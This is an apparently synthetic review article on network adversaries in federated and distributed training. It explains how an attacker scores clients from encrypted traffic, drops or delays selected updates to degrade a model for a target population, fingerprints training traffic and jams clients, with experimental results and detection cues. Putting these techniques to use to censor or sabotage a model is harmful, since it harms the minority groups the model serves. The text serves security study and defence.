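# Network Attacks on Distributed Learning and the Limits of Path Monitoring, Resilient Overlays and Secure Routing

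## How distributed training depends on the network

Distributed learning trains one machine-learning model on many machines, which exchange results over a network during training. The machines may be phones running a keyboard app, servers at several hospitals, or graphics processors in different countries. They mostly keep their data local and exchange updates, which are long lists of numbers used to change the model's parameters. An attacker on the network between them can block some of these updates without touching the data or the training code, and the model then learns only from the updates that arrive.

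The best-known form of distributed training is federated learning, which goes back to *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), by McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google. A server coordinates many clients, each training on its own data. The model owner is the party that runs the server and wants a good model. Google has trained next-word prediction and reply suggestions for Android this way, and Apple has trained speech recognition for Siri. Groups of hospitals and banks have built their own federated learning systems.

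### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model. Each client trains that model on its own data for a few passes, then works out the difference between the model it ended up with and the model it received. That difference is its update. The client sends it back, and the server averages the updates and adds the average to the old model:

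new model = old model + learning rate × mean of the received updates

In the notation of Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022), in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, this is

fₜ = fₜ₋₁ + η · (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₘ) / m

where fₜ is the model after round t, U₁ to Uₘ are the updates from m clients, and the learning rate η sets how far the model moves in one round. McMahan and colleagues originally weighted the mean by the amount of data each client holds, so that a phone with twice as many examples counts twice.

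The average includes only the updates that are received. If ten phones take part in a round and two belong to people who write in a minority language, those two supply a fifth of the average when all ten report. If their updates go missing, each of the other eight counts for an eighth instead of a tenth. The average can still be computed, but the model learns nothing about that language in that round.

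A training server has to continue when updates go missing, because real clients often drop out. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) described how Google's system for training on phones handled this. A phone could join only while it was idle, charging and on an unmetered network. The server chose a few hundred phones, waited a limited time for their reports and ignored any that arrived late. On average, 6% to 10% of phones dropped out because of computation errors, network failures or changes in their condition, such as someone picking up the phone, so the server typically invited 130% of the number it wanted. A round for the keyboard's next-word model took two or three minutes. Of about 1.5 million phone sessions analysed in the paper's supplement, 75% ended with a successful upload, 22% finished training but reported after the window had closed,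 and most of the rest were interrupted.

Updates that go missing for innocent reasons like these are called natural dropout. An attacker's interference can be mistaken for natural dropout, which also skews the model even without an attack. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) points out that a server which closes the round after the first reports favours devices with fast processors and good connections, so a language model may over-represent the people who own them. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) gives a medical example in which the clients representing minority populations drop out and the finished model performs poorly for those groups.

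Google has since moved its keyboard training to a different design. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, in which each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. Training runs later, on servers with protected hardware that keeps even the operator from reading the data. For a Japanese keyboard model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used every one. The older system ran for 38 days and 3,000 rounds but used data from only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million devices that were available at some point.

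There is still a deadline, because an upload that arrives after training has started does not count, but it is now days away instead of minutes. An attacker must block a phone for most of a week to keep it out, but doing so removes it from the entire run instead of just one round. Severi and colleagues assume the older design, with rounds.

### Peer-to-peer learning and training over the internet

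Some systems use peer-to-peer learning, in which machines send updates to one another, for instance around a ring, instead of to a server. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Federated Learning in CyberEdge Networks*, mention this arrangement as a way to avoid depending on a central machine. However, no single machine receives all the updates, which makes it harder to count the missing ones.

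Training large language models over the internet involves fewer and much larger participants. A common method is DiLoCo, which *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces back to federated learning. Each worker trains alone for a fixed number of steps, H, between exchanges, which cuts the number of exchanges by roughly a factor of H. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used a relative of DiLoCo with H = 30 to train a model with 72 billion parameters. Anyone with at least eight high-end Nvidia processors could participate. The participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds communicating. They exchanged updates through storage at the internet company Cloudflare instead of connecting to each other directly. Each participant uploaded a compressed update, a validator scored the submissions and chose which to use, and everyone downloaded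 the chosen ones.

That run averaged 16.9 contributors per round, so blocking one participant removes about a seventeenth of the round's work, whereas blocking one phone among several hundred has almost no effect overall. *Agora* (2026) describes a run that depends even more tightly on the network. Over 40 days, 330 machines trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters, with each machine holding only one stage of it. Intermediate results have to pass from stage to stage before there is any update, so a break between stages can stall the computation itself unless other machines can take over.

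### The path of an update

A phone charging at home might have an update to send, which in Google's 2019 system could range from kilobytes to tens of megabytes. The phone splits the update into packets, which travel by radio to the home router, over a line to the internet provider, usually through one or more other networks, and into the data centre where the server runs. The provider's network and these other networks are autonomous systems, meaning that each is under one administration and exchanges routes with others.

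Anyone nearby with a suitable transmitter can jam the radio signal on the access link, the first stretch of the network path. Severi and colleagues note that jamming is usually hard to defend against, but it ties the attacker to one place, so attacking clients in many cities would require many transmitters. Someone who has broken into a home router can also block a client's traffic, with less chance of being noticed. In factories or on roadsides, a gateway often collects the traffic of several devices, and *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) lists compromised gateways among the risks there.

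The next point of attack is the provider, where the operator, an intruder who has taken over one of its routers, or a government that can give the operator orders could interfere. A router may be harder to break into than a household device, but it can carry the traffic of many clients. Severi and colleagues are most concerned about this position because people with something in common often live in the same place and use the same provider. Their example is a state that wants to censor a word-prediction model in a minority language.

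Beyond the provider, an attacker who is not initially on the path can still get onto it. Autonomous systems learn routes from each other's announcements, so a false announcement can divert traffic into a network that should not carry it. Some deployments also send their traffic through an overlay network, a set of cooperating hosts that relay messages for one another over the internet. These hosts are mostly ordinary computers, which are somewhat easier to compromise than routers. The number of clients put at risk by a compromise depends on how many the overlay serves.

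The paths from all clients meet at the data centre. An attacker on the incoming link could see every client's traffic at once, but the model owner or its cloud provider is also best placed to monitor that link. A network adversary here means someone who can observe, drop, delay or divert traffic but does not control the server.

### What encryption leaves exposed

Google's 2019 system encrypted all its network traffic, and Severi and colleagues treat encryption as normal. Encryption keeps an eavesdropper from reading an update. Authentication, a cryptographic check sent with the data, lets the receiver detect and discard a forged or altered message. Together they address much of what Dang and colleagues say outsiders can do: eavesdrop on model traffic, replay it and tamper with it.

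Encryption does not hide the addresses, because routers need them to deliver the packets. An observer can still see that a particular phone's connection is exchanging traffic with the training server, when it does so, and roughly how much it sends. Severi and colleagues therefore assume that an adversary facing encrypted traffic can work out which clients take part in each round, but not what they send. The adversary can learn more by joining, since federated learning on consumer devices is open enough that an attacker can enrol its own device and receive the new model every round like any other client.

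Encryption does not guarantee delivery. An attacker who controls a router can drop, delay or redirect encrypted packets as easily as readable ones. If the attacker alters a message and the receiver rejects it, the effect is about the same as dropping it.

### When a lost packet becomes a lost update

Most federated systems send their updates over TCP, the internet's standard protocol for reliable delivery. The receiver acknowledges the data that arrives and the sender resends the rest, so dropping a packet does not necessarily drop the update.

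In *Surviving the Edge*, Mwanje, Obadofin and colleagues (2026) measured how poor network conditions affect federated learning. They ran Flower, a widely used federated learning framework, on clients about as weak as an early Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer) and made the network progressively worse. Packet loss below 30% had no effect on training. Between 30% and 50%, training time rose by 220% while accuracy fell by only 0.3%. Above 50%, training failed. Delay alone merely slowed training until it exceeded five seconds in one direction, and then connections no longer opened. *FedComm* (2022) compares TCP, which resends lost packets, with UDP, a simpler protocol that does not. Training over UDP took the same time whatever the loss, but the trained model's accuracy became erratic, particularly on 3G connections.

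An attacker who wants to remove an update has to break the transfer or stall it until the round is over. Stalling is easier, and it works because rounds have deadlines. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) describes fixed-length rounds that leave out any client too slow to train or upload, and Google's 2019 system also ignored late reports. Tripling the length of a run is a nuisance on a testbed, but a similar slowdown could make many updates miss a reporting window of a few minutes and be left out.

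Mwanje and colleagues also switched off clients, with Flower configured to continue training with as few as 10% of them. Accuracy did not change significantly until 90% had failed. This result is more reassuring about accidental failures than about attacks, because an attacker can choose which clients fail.

### Two threats and one claim

Selective update dropping means blocking the updates of a few chosen clients while letting all other traffic through. The attacker chooses clients whose data helps the model learn about a target population, the class or group of data on which the attacker wants the model to fail. In one experiment by Severi and colleagues, with encrypted traffic, an attack on five clients cut a text classifier's accuracy on one class from 87% to 22%.

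In endpoint poisoning, a machine that takes part in the training sends harmful updates, either because the attacker enrolled it or because the attacker has taken it over. The network traffic looks normal because the update leaves the client properly encrypted and arrives on time. Google's 2019 system used attestation, a check that a genuine device is running the genuine app. Bonawitz and colleagues credited attestation with some protection against compromised devices, but left open the case of people who use genuine phones to steer a model.

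Severi and colleagues call this sort of attack "edge-level". The edge here means the participating machines at the ends of the network, and not the routers at a provider's border. (Dang and colleagues speak of "edge clients" in the same sense, but they also call gateways edge nodes, so the word needs watching.)

*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* discusses three known types of network defence before presenting its own defence, which runs on the server. The three are monitoring paths to find faulty ones, building resilient overlays, and securing routing protocols. Severi and colleagues grant that these might make a system more robust, but judge them "generally not effective against stealthy attacks, such as targeted update dropping", or against edge-level attacks such as model poisoning. They add that the owner of a federated system often might not control the network.

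The paper reports no experiment to support this claim. It measures the attacks and the server-side defence, but for the network defences it cites four earlier works without testing any of them. The claim is an informed opinion, because Cristina Nita-Rotaru, one of the paper's authors, also co-wrote three of those works. The words "generally" and "often" also allow for many exceptions.

The claim is also easier to believe for endpoint poisoning than for selective dropping. A network that delivers every packet faithfully will deliver poisoned updates too, so for poisoning the claim is nearly true by definition. Selective dropping happens inside the network, where these defences work, and a relay that carried the blocked update around the attacker would defeat the attack. The paragraph gives no reason why monitoring, overlays or secured routing should fail to notice or avoid an attacker who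 drops a handful of clients' traffic and lets everything else pass.

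## Dropping selected clients' updates

Severi and colleagues describe an attack that is hard to notice because it does harm without blocking anywhere near half the clients. In their experiments with 60 clients, ten of which take part in each round, blocking five clients removes about 8% of the updates. Google's phones dropped out 6% to 10% of the time without any attack, so counting missing updates would not be enough to reveal this one.

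Severi and colleagues present their work as the first study of network-level adversaries in federated learning, which is fair if it means blocking traffic to harm one population. Seven months earlier, Shi and Sagduyu (2022), in *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, had studied an attacker who chooses which of ten radio sensors to jam, but with the aim of lowering the model's overall accuracy. Severi and colleagues' results do not seem to have been independently replicated as of December 2026, although their code is public.

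### Why a few clients can matter

Clients' data differ in practice, so when a few clients are lost, the others may not supply the same information. *Mitigating Persistent Client Dropout in Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) makes this point about peer-to-peer learning, where the permanent loss of even one client can significantly harm the shared model if the data are uneven.

Severi and colleagues distributed the data very unevenly across clients. In their experiments with 60 clients, only 15 held any examples of the target class, which made up 60% of the data on each of those 15. An attacker who blocks five clients at random will hit one or two of the 15 on average, but one who knows which clients hold the class can block five of them and remove a third of all its examples.

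The damage can exceed a third because the model may also get worse at the target class during rounds that include no client with that class. Every update averaged in those rounds comes from clients training on other classes. When all 15 clients with the target class are reporting, about 4% of rounds include none of them, and silencing five raises that to about 14%.

The attacker has to block enough clients to have a significant effect, but blocking too many spoils the model as a whole, and the server may then suspect an attack instead of ordinary packet loss.

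### Scoring the clients

The attacker usually does not know who holds the target data, and so begins by watching. For this it needs some examples of the target class and a copy of the global model after every round. It runs each model on the examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The fall in loss during round t is

Lₜ = ℓ(fₜ₋₁, D) − ℓ(fₜ, D)

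where fₜ₋₁ and fₜ are the models before and after the round, D is the attacker's set of examples and ℓ is the loss. A positive value means that the round improved the model on the target class.

If traffic is unencrypted, the attacker can read each client's update and compute the model that client alone would have produced. It then uses that model in place of fₜ to get a separate figure for each client. Severi and colleagues include this case only to show the most damage the attack could do.

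If traffic is encrypted, the attacker sees only which clients took part in each round and the combined model that resulted. It credits each of the ten participants with the full drop in loss for that round, then scores each client by its average credit over the rounds it joined. A client that took part in rounds 4, 11 and 19, when the loss fell by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, would score 0.2. The attacker blocks the highest-scoring clients and can keep revising which clients it blocks as training continues.

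This works because clients with the target data tend to be present when the model improves on it. If 15 of 60 clients have the target data, rounds that include a particular one of them have 3.1 such clients on average, counting that client, compared with 2.3 in rounds that include a particular client without the data. This difference is modest, so the attacker learns little about any client from one round and has to average over more rounds until the two groups separate.

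Pejó, Tótth and Biczók (2020), in *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, had already shown that someone can rank clients from the same two pieces of information, the combined updates and the lists of participants. They gave clients image data with different proportions of scrambled labels and tried to recover the order. A client gained a point if its round improved the model more than the round before. It lost a point if the next round brought a bigger improvement, or if its own round made the model worse. The resulting order was much better than a random one in every setting they tried, with 5, 25 or 100 clients, but it became less accurate as the number of clients grew. They were measuring the general quality of each client's data and did not consider an attacker on the network.

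Their rules compare neighbouring rounds, whereas Severi and colleagues take a plain average. Models usually learn fastest at the start, so a plain average favours clients that happened to take part early. Pejó and colleagues tried ignoring the first few rounds, among other refinements, and gained little, so this bias may not matter much in practice.

### How long the attacker has to watch

Watching for longer gives the attacker a better list of clients to drop, but it also lets the model learn the target class. Severi and colleagues estimate the waiting time with the coupon collector's problem, a standard probability problem about how many packets of cards someone must buy to complete a set. Here the cards are the clients with target data, and each round is a packet of ten.

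Let n be the number of clients, m the number in each round and k the number holding target data. If the attacker wants to see K of those k clients at least once, the expected wait is about

(n / m) × (H_k − H_(k−K)) rounds

where H_i is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/i, and H_0 is zero. With n = 60, m = 10 and k = 15, waiting for all 15 takes 6 × H_15 = 6 × 3.32, or about 20 rounds. The paper gives roughly 16, because it replaces the harmonic number with a logarithm: 6 × ln 15 = 16.2. That shortcut is harmless for large k, but at k = 15 it loses almost four rounds. The harmonic sum is itself slightly too high, since it treats clients as arriving one at a time instead of ten together, and the true average is nearer 19.

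An attacker who needs only five of the 15 can start much sooner. The formula then gives 6 × (H_15 − H_10), or a little over two rounds.

With unencrypted traffic, the attacker mostly has to wait for clients to take part. After five rounds, nine of the 15 clients will on average have taken part at least once. By then, Severi and colleagues had correctly identified eight on DBPedia, a text dataset, and nine on FashionMNIST, a clothing image dataset. After 20 rounds, they had identified all 15 on DBPedia and an average of 14.75 on FashionMNIST.

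For encrypted traffic, the paper uses a different calculation, based on elimination. If a round does not improve the model on the target class, the attacker can rule out every client that took part. The paper estimates the chance that a round includes no client with target data as about (1 − 15/60)¹⁰, or 5.6%. (The exact figure is 4.2%, because the server does not pick the same client twice in a round.) From its estimate, the paper derives an average wait of 26 rounds to reach a precision of 30%, meaning that 30% of the remaining suspects hold the target data. This is a weak result, since 15 of the 60 clients hold such data and an attacker guessing at random would already have a precision of 25%.

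The scoring method did much better than that in the experiments, presumably because it uses the size of each improvement and not just whether there was one. After 30 rounds of encrypted training, ten of the 15 top-ranked clients on DBPedia held the target class, as did nine of 15 on FashionMNIST. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits shared among 100 clients, the figure was only 4.75, although guessing would have found about two.

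Part of the reason is that each EMNIST client takes part in a tenth of the rounds, compared with a sixth for DBPedia, so the attacker learns about it more slowly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because after 50 rounds an EMNIST client has taken part about five times, as often as a DBPedia client after 30, and the attacker had still found only 6.25 of the 15. Severi and colleagues suggest that the classes in the harder datasets are more distinct, so when the clients that hold the target class are absent, the model forgets it more sharply and the loss jumps, which lets the attacker identify those clients.

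### Effects on the trained models

The EMNIST experiments used about 100,000 images of digits, split equally among 100 clients. The FashionMNIST experiments used pictures of ten types of clothing, with 400 pictures for each of 60 clients. The DBPedia experiments used encyclopedia articles in 14 categories, with 1,000 articles for each of 60 clients. The models were small neural networks with two convolutional and two linear layers, and the text model also started from pretrained word vectors. The server picked ten clients per round. The target was always a whole class, such as one digit.

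In the main experiment, training lasted 100 rounds on EMNIST and 200 on the other two datasets. When traffic was encrypted, the attacker watched for 30 rounds and then blocked the clients on its list every time they took part. The table gives the final accuracy on the target class, averaged over four trials, when 15 clients held data from that class.

| Dataset | No attack | 5 random clients blocked | 5 chosen clients blocked, encrypted | 5 chosen clients blocked, unencrypted | 15 chosen clients blocked, encrypted |
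|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 80% | 82% | 78% | 74% | 71% |
| FashionMNIST | 55% | 53% | 38% | 23% | 1% |
| DBPedia | 53% | 54% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

Blocking five clients at random had almost no effect. On DBPedia, blocking 15 at random, a quarter of all the clients, lowered accuracy only from 53% to 45%. Choosing which clients to block, instead of blocking at random, did far more damage on DBPedia and substantially more on FashionMNIST.

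On EMNIST, the encrypted attack on five clients had no clear effect. Accuracy fell from 80% to 78%, a change no larger than the rise to 82% when the attacker blocked clients at random. With only four trials, the results are noisy. Without any attack, accuracy on the same FashionMNIST class averaged 55% after 200 rounds in one set of runs and 47% after 300 rounds in another. The attack had a clearer effect on EMNIST when nine clients held the target digit instead of 15. Blocking three clients then cut accuracy from 66% to 58%.

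The poor EMNIST result comes mainly from choosing the wrong clients. Severi and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows from the start which clients hold the target class and blocks five of them throughout. This cut accuracy on EMNIST from 80% to 66%. On DBPedia, accuracy fell to 6%, the same as under the encrypted attack, which required 30 rounds of observation first. Knowing which clients hold the class may therefore be less useful on DBPedia than identifying which contribute most to it.

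Under the encrypted attack, the DBPedia model's accuracy on the target class also fell during training, from 19% at the halfway point to 6% at the end. Over the same period, the model without an attack improved from 36% to 53%. On EMNIST, the attacked model kept learning and was only slightly behind the model without an attack.

Severi and colleagues emphasise in their introduction that accuracy on DBPedia fell from 87% to 17% after the loss of five clients. This result comes from a longer experiment with 300 rounds, a different target class and unencrypted traffic. The introduction does not mention the lack of encryption, although it promises results under "realistic conditions such as encrypted channels" shortly before giving the figure. With encryption, accuracy in the same experiment fell to 22%. Encryption therefore made little difference in this case, but 22% is the figure to quote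 for a real system.

In the longer experiment, the attack's effect also depended heavily on the task. With encrypted traffic and five clients blocked, accuracy on three DBPedia classes fell from 54% to 12%, from 87% to 22% and from 60% to 12%. On three FashionMNIST classes, it fell from 47% to 39%, from 95% to 94% and from 87% to 82%. Both tasks had the same number of clients, the same share holding the target class and the same number blocked. Severi and colleagues' remark about forgetting may explain some of the difference, but they did not test it. Nobody could have predicted from the attack alone which classes would lose the most accuracy.

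### How noticeable the attack is

Overall accuracy, which model owners usually watch, fell only slightly, by 1% on average with encrypted traffic and by 3.88% without encryption. However, these averages include many cases in which the attack failed. When accuracy on one DBPedia class fell from 87% to 22%, overall accuracy fell from 96% to 92%. Accuracy on the other 13 classes hardly fell, since a loss of 65 percentage points on one of 14 equally common classes would by itself lower overall accuracy by between four and five points.

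A model owner who saw 92% might well be satisfied, having no attack-free run to compare it with. Testing each class separately would reveal the problem, but only if the owner had thought to treat the target population as a class. This is easy to do for ten digits but harder for speakers of a dialect whom the owner has never counted.

The record of which clients report reveals more than the number of missing updates. In a run of 200 rounds with ten of 60 clients per round, the server would request an update from each blocked client about 28 times after the attack began and never receive one. Natural dropout at 10% would practically never produce such a streak. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* recommends tracking dropout over time for this reason, though mainly to detect clients that deliberately withdraw at a critical stage. An attacker could respond by letting some updates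 through, but this would weaken the attack. The streak would also be hard to see in a very large system, where the server seldom selects the same phone twice.

Severi and colleagues also found that a few poisoned updates increase the damage, and that a server can counter the dropped updates by picking useful clients more often.

### Seeing only some of the clients

An internet provider sees its own customers but not its competitors'. Severi and colleagues modeled this by limiting the attacker to a fixed group of clients chosen before the attack. Cristina Nita-Rotaru, who presented the work at a 2023 conference, called this the most realistic of their three attackers.

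On FashionMNIST, with encrypted traffic, an attacker who could see 20 of the 60 clients still reduced accuracy on the target class by about 43.6% in relative terms. The same relative fall from the 55% in the main experiment would leave about 31%, whereas an attacker who could see all 60 and blocked ten left 13%.

The result depends on which 20 clients the attacker sees. The experiment varied how likely this group was to include clients with the target data, and the attack worked better when that was more likely. A provider with a small share of all clients could therefore be very well placed to attack if it serves most of the target population, but a provider of the same size elsewhere might see hardly any clients worth blocking.

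### From the simulation to a real system

The experiments simulate training but not a network. They block a client by leaving its update out of the average, so the attacker never has to defeat TCP's resending or stall a transfer until a deadline passes. The attacker is also given a correct list of participants. A real attacker would have to recognise the training traffic and connect a client's appearances across rounds, even if the client's network address had changed. In her talk, Nita-Rotaru said that the attacker must also keep up the interference throughout training, and that information about the whole network is hard to get.

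The attack also relies on two assumptions about the attacker's knowledge that may not hold. The attacker needs representative examples of the target class, which are easy to obtain for digits or a written language but harder to obtain for the patients of a particular hospital. The attacker must also receive every global model. In Severi and colleagues' protocol, the server sends each new model to all clients, so one enrolled device is enough. If the server instead sent models only to the clients it picked for the round, with ten of 60 clients per round, a single device would receive one model in six, and the attacker would need many devices to compare consecutive models reliably. Pejó and colleagues proposed restricting access to the model in roughly this way to defeat their own ranking method.

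The attack may be weaker against real populations than it was in the experiments, which targeted whole classes. Only clients in the chosen group of 9, 12 or 15 had any examples of the target class. People who speak a dialect, however, share most of their vocabulary with everyone else, so other clients' updates would probably preserve some of the model's ability to serve them. Severi and colleagues say their approach could extend to parts of a class, but they did not test this.

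The number of clients matters most. The scoring method requires the attacker to observe the same client several times. With 60 clients, the attacker observes each one about five times in the first 30 rounds. With a million phones and 300 taking part in each round, each phone would take part once every 3,333 rounds on average, and Google's earlier keyboard training lasted 3,000 rounds. The attacker would get about one observation per phone and would have to separate that phone's effect from those of 299 others. If 10,000 phones held the target data, the attacker would also have to block thousands of them to remove a third.

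The scoring method also works poorly in very small systems. If six hospitals all take part in every round, they receive the same credit, and the method cannot distinguish them when traffic is encrypted. The method therefore suits systems of intermediate size, with enough clients for the server to pick a different subset each round but few enough that the same clients keep returning.

An attacker may not need the scoring method if public information shows which hospital treats a certain disease or in which region people speak a certain language. It could then block those clients starting in the first round, much like the attacker with perfect knowledge in the experiments. This works at any scale if one network carries most of the relevant traffic, but blocking a whole region would be much more conspicuous than blocking five clients.

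Larger simulations provide some evidence that losing particular clients harms a model, although the losses they concern are accidental. Hard, Girgis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning*, simulated systems in which only the slow clients had certain kinds of data. In one, 800 of 3,400 clients held all the handwritten digits from 0 to 4, and typically took 152 seconds to respond, compared with 59 for the others. In another, 93,882 of 342,477 clients held all the questions and answers about mathematics and the programming language C++.

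Hard and colleagues then had the server invite more clients than it needed and discard late updates, as Google's 2019 system did. When the slow clients were much slower than the rest, this generally lowered accuracy on the data that only they held. An attacker could produce a similar effect by delaying traffic instead of dropping it. But more than a fifth of the clients were slow in these simulations, so the results do not show that delaying a handful of clients would be enough in a system of that size.

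### Related attacks since 2022

Qian, Shen and colleagues later tested other ways of choosing which updates to drop in *DROPFL*, a conference poster from April 2024. Their attacker controlled some clients' upload channels. In one version it always blocked these clients, and in another it blocked them only some of the time to avoid detection. In the most sophisticated version, it read their updates, estimated each one's Shapley value (a measure from game theory of how much a participant adds to a joint result), and blocked the most valuable updates first.

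The effect was mild. In one experiment with uneven data, the Shapley version reduced accuracy from 47.8% to 44.5%. But Qian and colleagues measured accuracy over all classes, and Severi and colleagues' attack would also look mild by that measure. In both studies, dropping did more harm when the data were uneven. *DROPFL* does not show how much a particular population would suffer, and its Shapley attacker has to read the updates, which an attacker on the network could not do if they were encrypted. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025), which studies vehicles that train a model together over radio, likewise found that jamming the best performers does more damage than jamming at random.

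In more recent work, the attacker runs the server rather than attacking from the network. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that combine updates inside protected hardware. The server's operator cannot tamper with the updates there but still controls what goes in. In an experiment with 100 clients, the operator excluded 25 that held pictures of trucks, and the finished model was poor at recognising trucks.

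This attacker can find the right clients much more efficiently than an attacker on the network. It can return the protected hardware to an earlier state, rerun the same round without certain clients, and compare the two models. Repeating this with different groups gradually reveals which clients hold which data, so the attacker doesn't need exact knowledge in advance. A network attacker sees each round only once and has to separate the effects of all the clients that took part.

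*DIST-FL* proposes using several servers that tell one another which updates have arrived, so that the server in charge cannot leave some out unnoticed. *PRoVeFL* (2026) also requires its protocol to detect a malicious server that selectively drops updates, and assumes that at least one server is honest. Comparing the servers' records can expose an update that one server received and another ignored, but it cannot recover an update that an attacker near the client stopped before it reached any server.

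## Traffic analysis, jamming and delay

Severi and colleagues gave their simulated attacker a list of participants. A real attacker would have to work out that list from the size, timing and direction of encrypted messages, which is called traffic analysis. Federated learning is a fairly easy target for this because every round follows the same pattern.

### What encrypted training traffic reveals

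In each round a client downloads the model, exchanges almost no traffic while it trains, and then uploads its update. Models usually store each parameter as a four-byte (32-bit) number, so an uncompressed update for a model with a million parameters is about 4 MB. Encryption barely changes that size. The gap between download and upload depends on how long the client takes to train.

In *Beyond Assumptions*, Hayek, Murthy and colleagues (2025) measured this pattern on a private 5G network where six Raspberry Pis trained a 2.9 MB image model. Downloading the model took 1.2 seconds on average, and uploading it took 4.4 seconds. Communication took up about 27% of each round, and computation took up most of the rest.

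Some of the identical Raspberry Pis trained for longer than others, mainly because they held more data. When Hayek and colleagues divided the computing time by the number of examples, most of the difference disappeared. An observer might therefore be able to estimate how much data each client holds, at least if the clients use the same hardware. The observer would not learn what the data are about, which an attacker needs to know to harm a target population.

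### Recognising the type of model

Several recent experiments have tried to identify a model's type from its network traffic, which is known as fingerprinting. The early evidence was limited. Shuvo and Hossain (2025), in *Fingerprinting Deep Learning Models via Network Traffic Patterns in Federated Learning*, ran the server and all the clients on one computer. Their best classifier correctly labelled all 23 test recordings as coming from either a convolutional network, often used for images, or a recurrent network, often used for sequences.

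Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, moved the experiment to Wi-Fi, with two laptops and a small Nvidia computer as clients. An observer at the access point recorded traffic for four to five minutes at a time. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of true cases found. FLARE scored 99% for convolutional networks and 98% for recurrent ones when its training had covered all the model types. The scores fell to 91% and 88% when the test included unfamiliar types.

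These scores may partly reflect the task rather than the model, because the convolutional networks trained only on images and the recurrent networks only on sequences such as heart recordings. *FLARE* also assumes that each client trains only one model at a time and keeps the same hardware address, although many devices now change theirs to avoid tracking.

An outsider can observe less on 5G than on Wi-Fi, because individual packets are not visible. However, the base station sends each device unencrypted messages that schedule when and how much it transmits. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) used these messages to distinguish convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers, the type used in large language models. It achieved an average F1 score of 0.930 from five-minute recordings, compared with 0.834 for an adapted version of FLARE's method on the same data. FLINT did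 better partly because it filled in scheduling messages that the receiver had missed, and partly because it analysed the timing of training rounds in more detail, which helps when different models have updates of similar size.

### Finding the participants

Recognising a model is much easier when the observer already knows that the device is training one. Shuvo and colleagues also tested FLINT on unfamiliar traffic, which it should have rejected. It rejected only 11.1% and classified the rest as one of the three model types it could recognise.

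This would be a serious problem in a busy cell. Suppose ten of 200 devices are taking part in training and the rest produce traffic like the unfamiliar traffic in the test. FLINT's threshold was set to keep about 90% of familiar traffic, so it would pick out about nine of the participants, along with 169 other devices. FLINT therefore cannot yet supply the list of participants that Severi and colleagues' attacker needs.

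An internet provider can find a run's clients more easily by seeing which customers connect to the training server. Fingerprinting adds little because all the clients in a run normally train the same model. An attacker could use it to learn which of several runs a device belongs to, but would still have to find the clients with the target data, for example by scoring them on changes in the model's loss.

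### Jamming when the server waits for everyone

A jammer transmits radio noise so that a receiver cannot make out the real signal. Shuvo and colleagues jammed selected clients in their 5G testbed. They began with synchronous training, in which the server waits for every selected client before it updates the model.

With a convolutional network, jammed rounds took an average of 243 seconds, up from 44. With a recurrent network, they took 195 seconds, up from 26. Total training time rose by 152% and 157%, respectively. Final accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points for the convolutional network and 1.3 for the recurrent one. Rounds returned to their usual length as soon as the jamming stopped.

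The model stayed accurate because the server waited for the jammed clients' late updates before changing it. This kind of attack is also easy to notice, since the server can identify which client it is waiting for.

Slow clients can delay a synchronous server without any attack, but usually by much less than an attack would. In *CLIP* (2025), moving clients from 5G to 4G lengthened rounds by 12.7%. Hayek and colleagues found that heavy use of the network by four other phones raised communication time from 3.7 to 6.6 seconds. An attack that only doubled the transfer time could therefore be mistaken for congestion, but a round that takes five times as long should prompt an investigation.

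*FLARE* includes a milder attack that cut a client's data rate by two-thirds instead of jamming it. When the server waited for every client, slowing one more than doubled the time a convolutional network needed to reach 90% accuracy, but added only 20% for a recurrent network. When the attacker mistook a convolutional network for a recurrent one and throttled it accordingly, the delay was only 0.1%. Knowing the type of model can therefore help an attacker decide how much to slow a connection, but it matters less to one who blocks the connection completely. *FLINT* does not compare its jamming with jamming by an attacker who has no fingerprint, so it is unclear how much the fingerprint helped.

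### Jamming when the server does not wait

In asynchronous training, the server changes the model whenever an update arrives, so one slow client doesn't hold up the others. *FTTE* (2025) explains that this also lets in stale updates, which clients computed from an older version of the model. A stale update may push the model in a direction that is no longer useful. The problem is worse when clients hold different kinds of data.

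Shuvo and colleagues found that jamming an asynchronous system raised the model's loss without stalling the system. With the convolutional network, the loss recovered within a few updates after a short burst of jamming, but continuous jamming left it 6.66 above its normal level. With the recurrent network, they jammed only from about the 39th update to the 45th. The loss kept rising for about 15 more updates before it began to fall, and ended 0.16 above normal. Final accuracy was almost the same as without jamming.

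The harm can outlast the jamming because each new update starts from a model that earlier updates have damaged. However, the testbed had only three clients, so each had far more influence than one phone among hundreds would. *FLINT* also does not report results for individual classes of data, so these tests do not show whether jamming could harm a chosen population.

### Jamming when the server has a deadline

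If rounds have a deadline, as in Google's 2019 system, the server leaves out a jammed client's update, so the attack reduces the data the model learns from instead of delaying training.

Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026) tested a disconnection attack on ten Raspberry Pis standing in for drones in *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*. They forced clients off the Wi-Fi network rather than jamming the radio signal, which was possible because the network did not authenticate disconnection messages. The attack began with two clients in the fifth of ten rounds and grew to eight clients by the eighth round. Final accuracy fell from 57.0% to 49.8% when the clients had similar data, and from 55.4% to 39.6% when their data were uneven.

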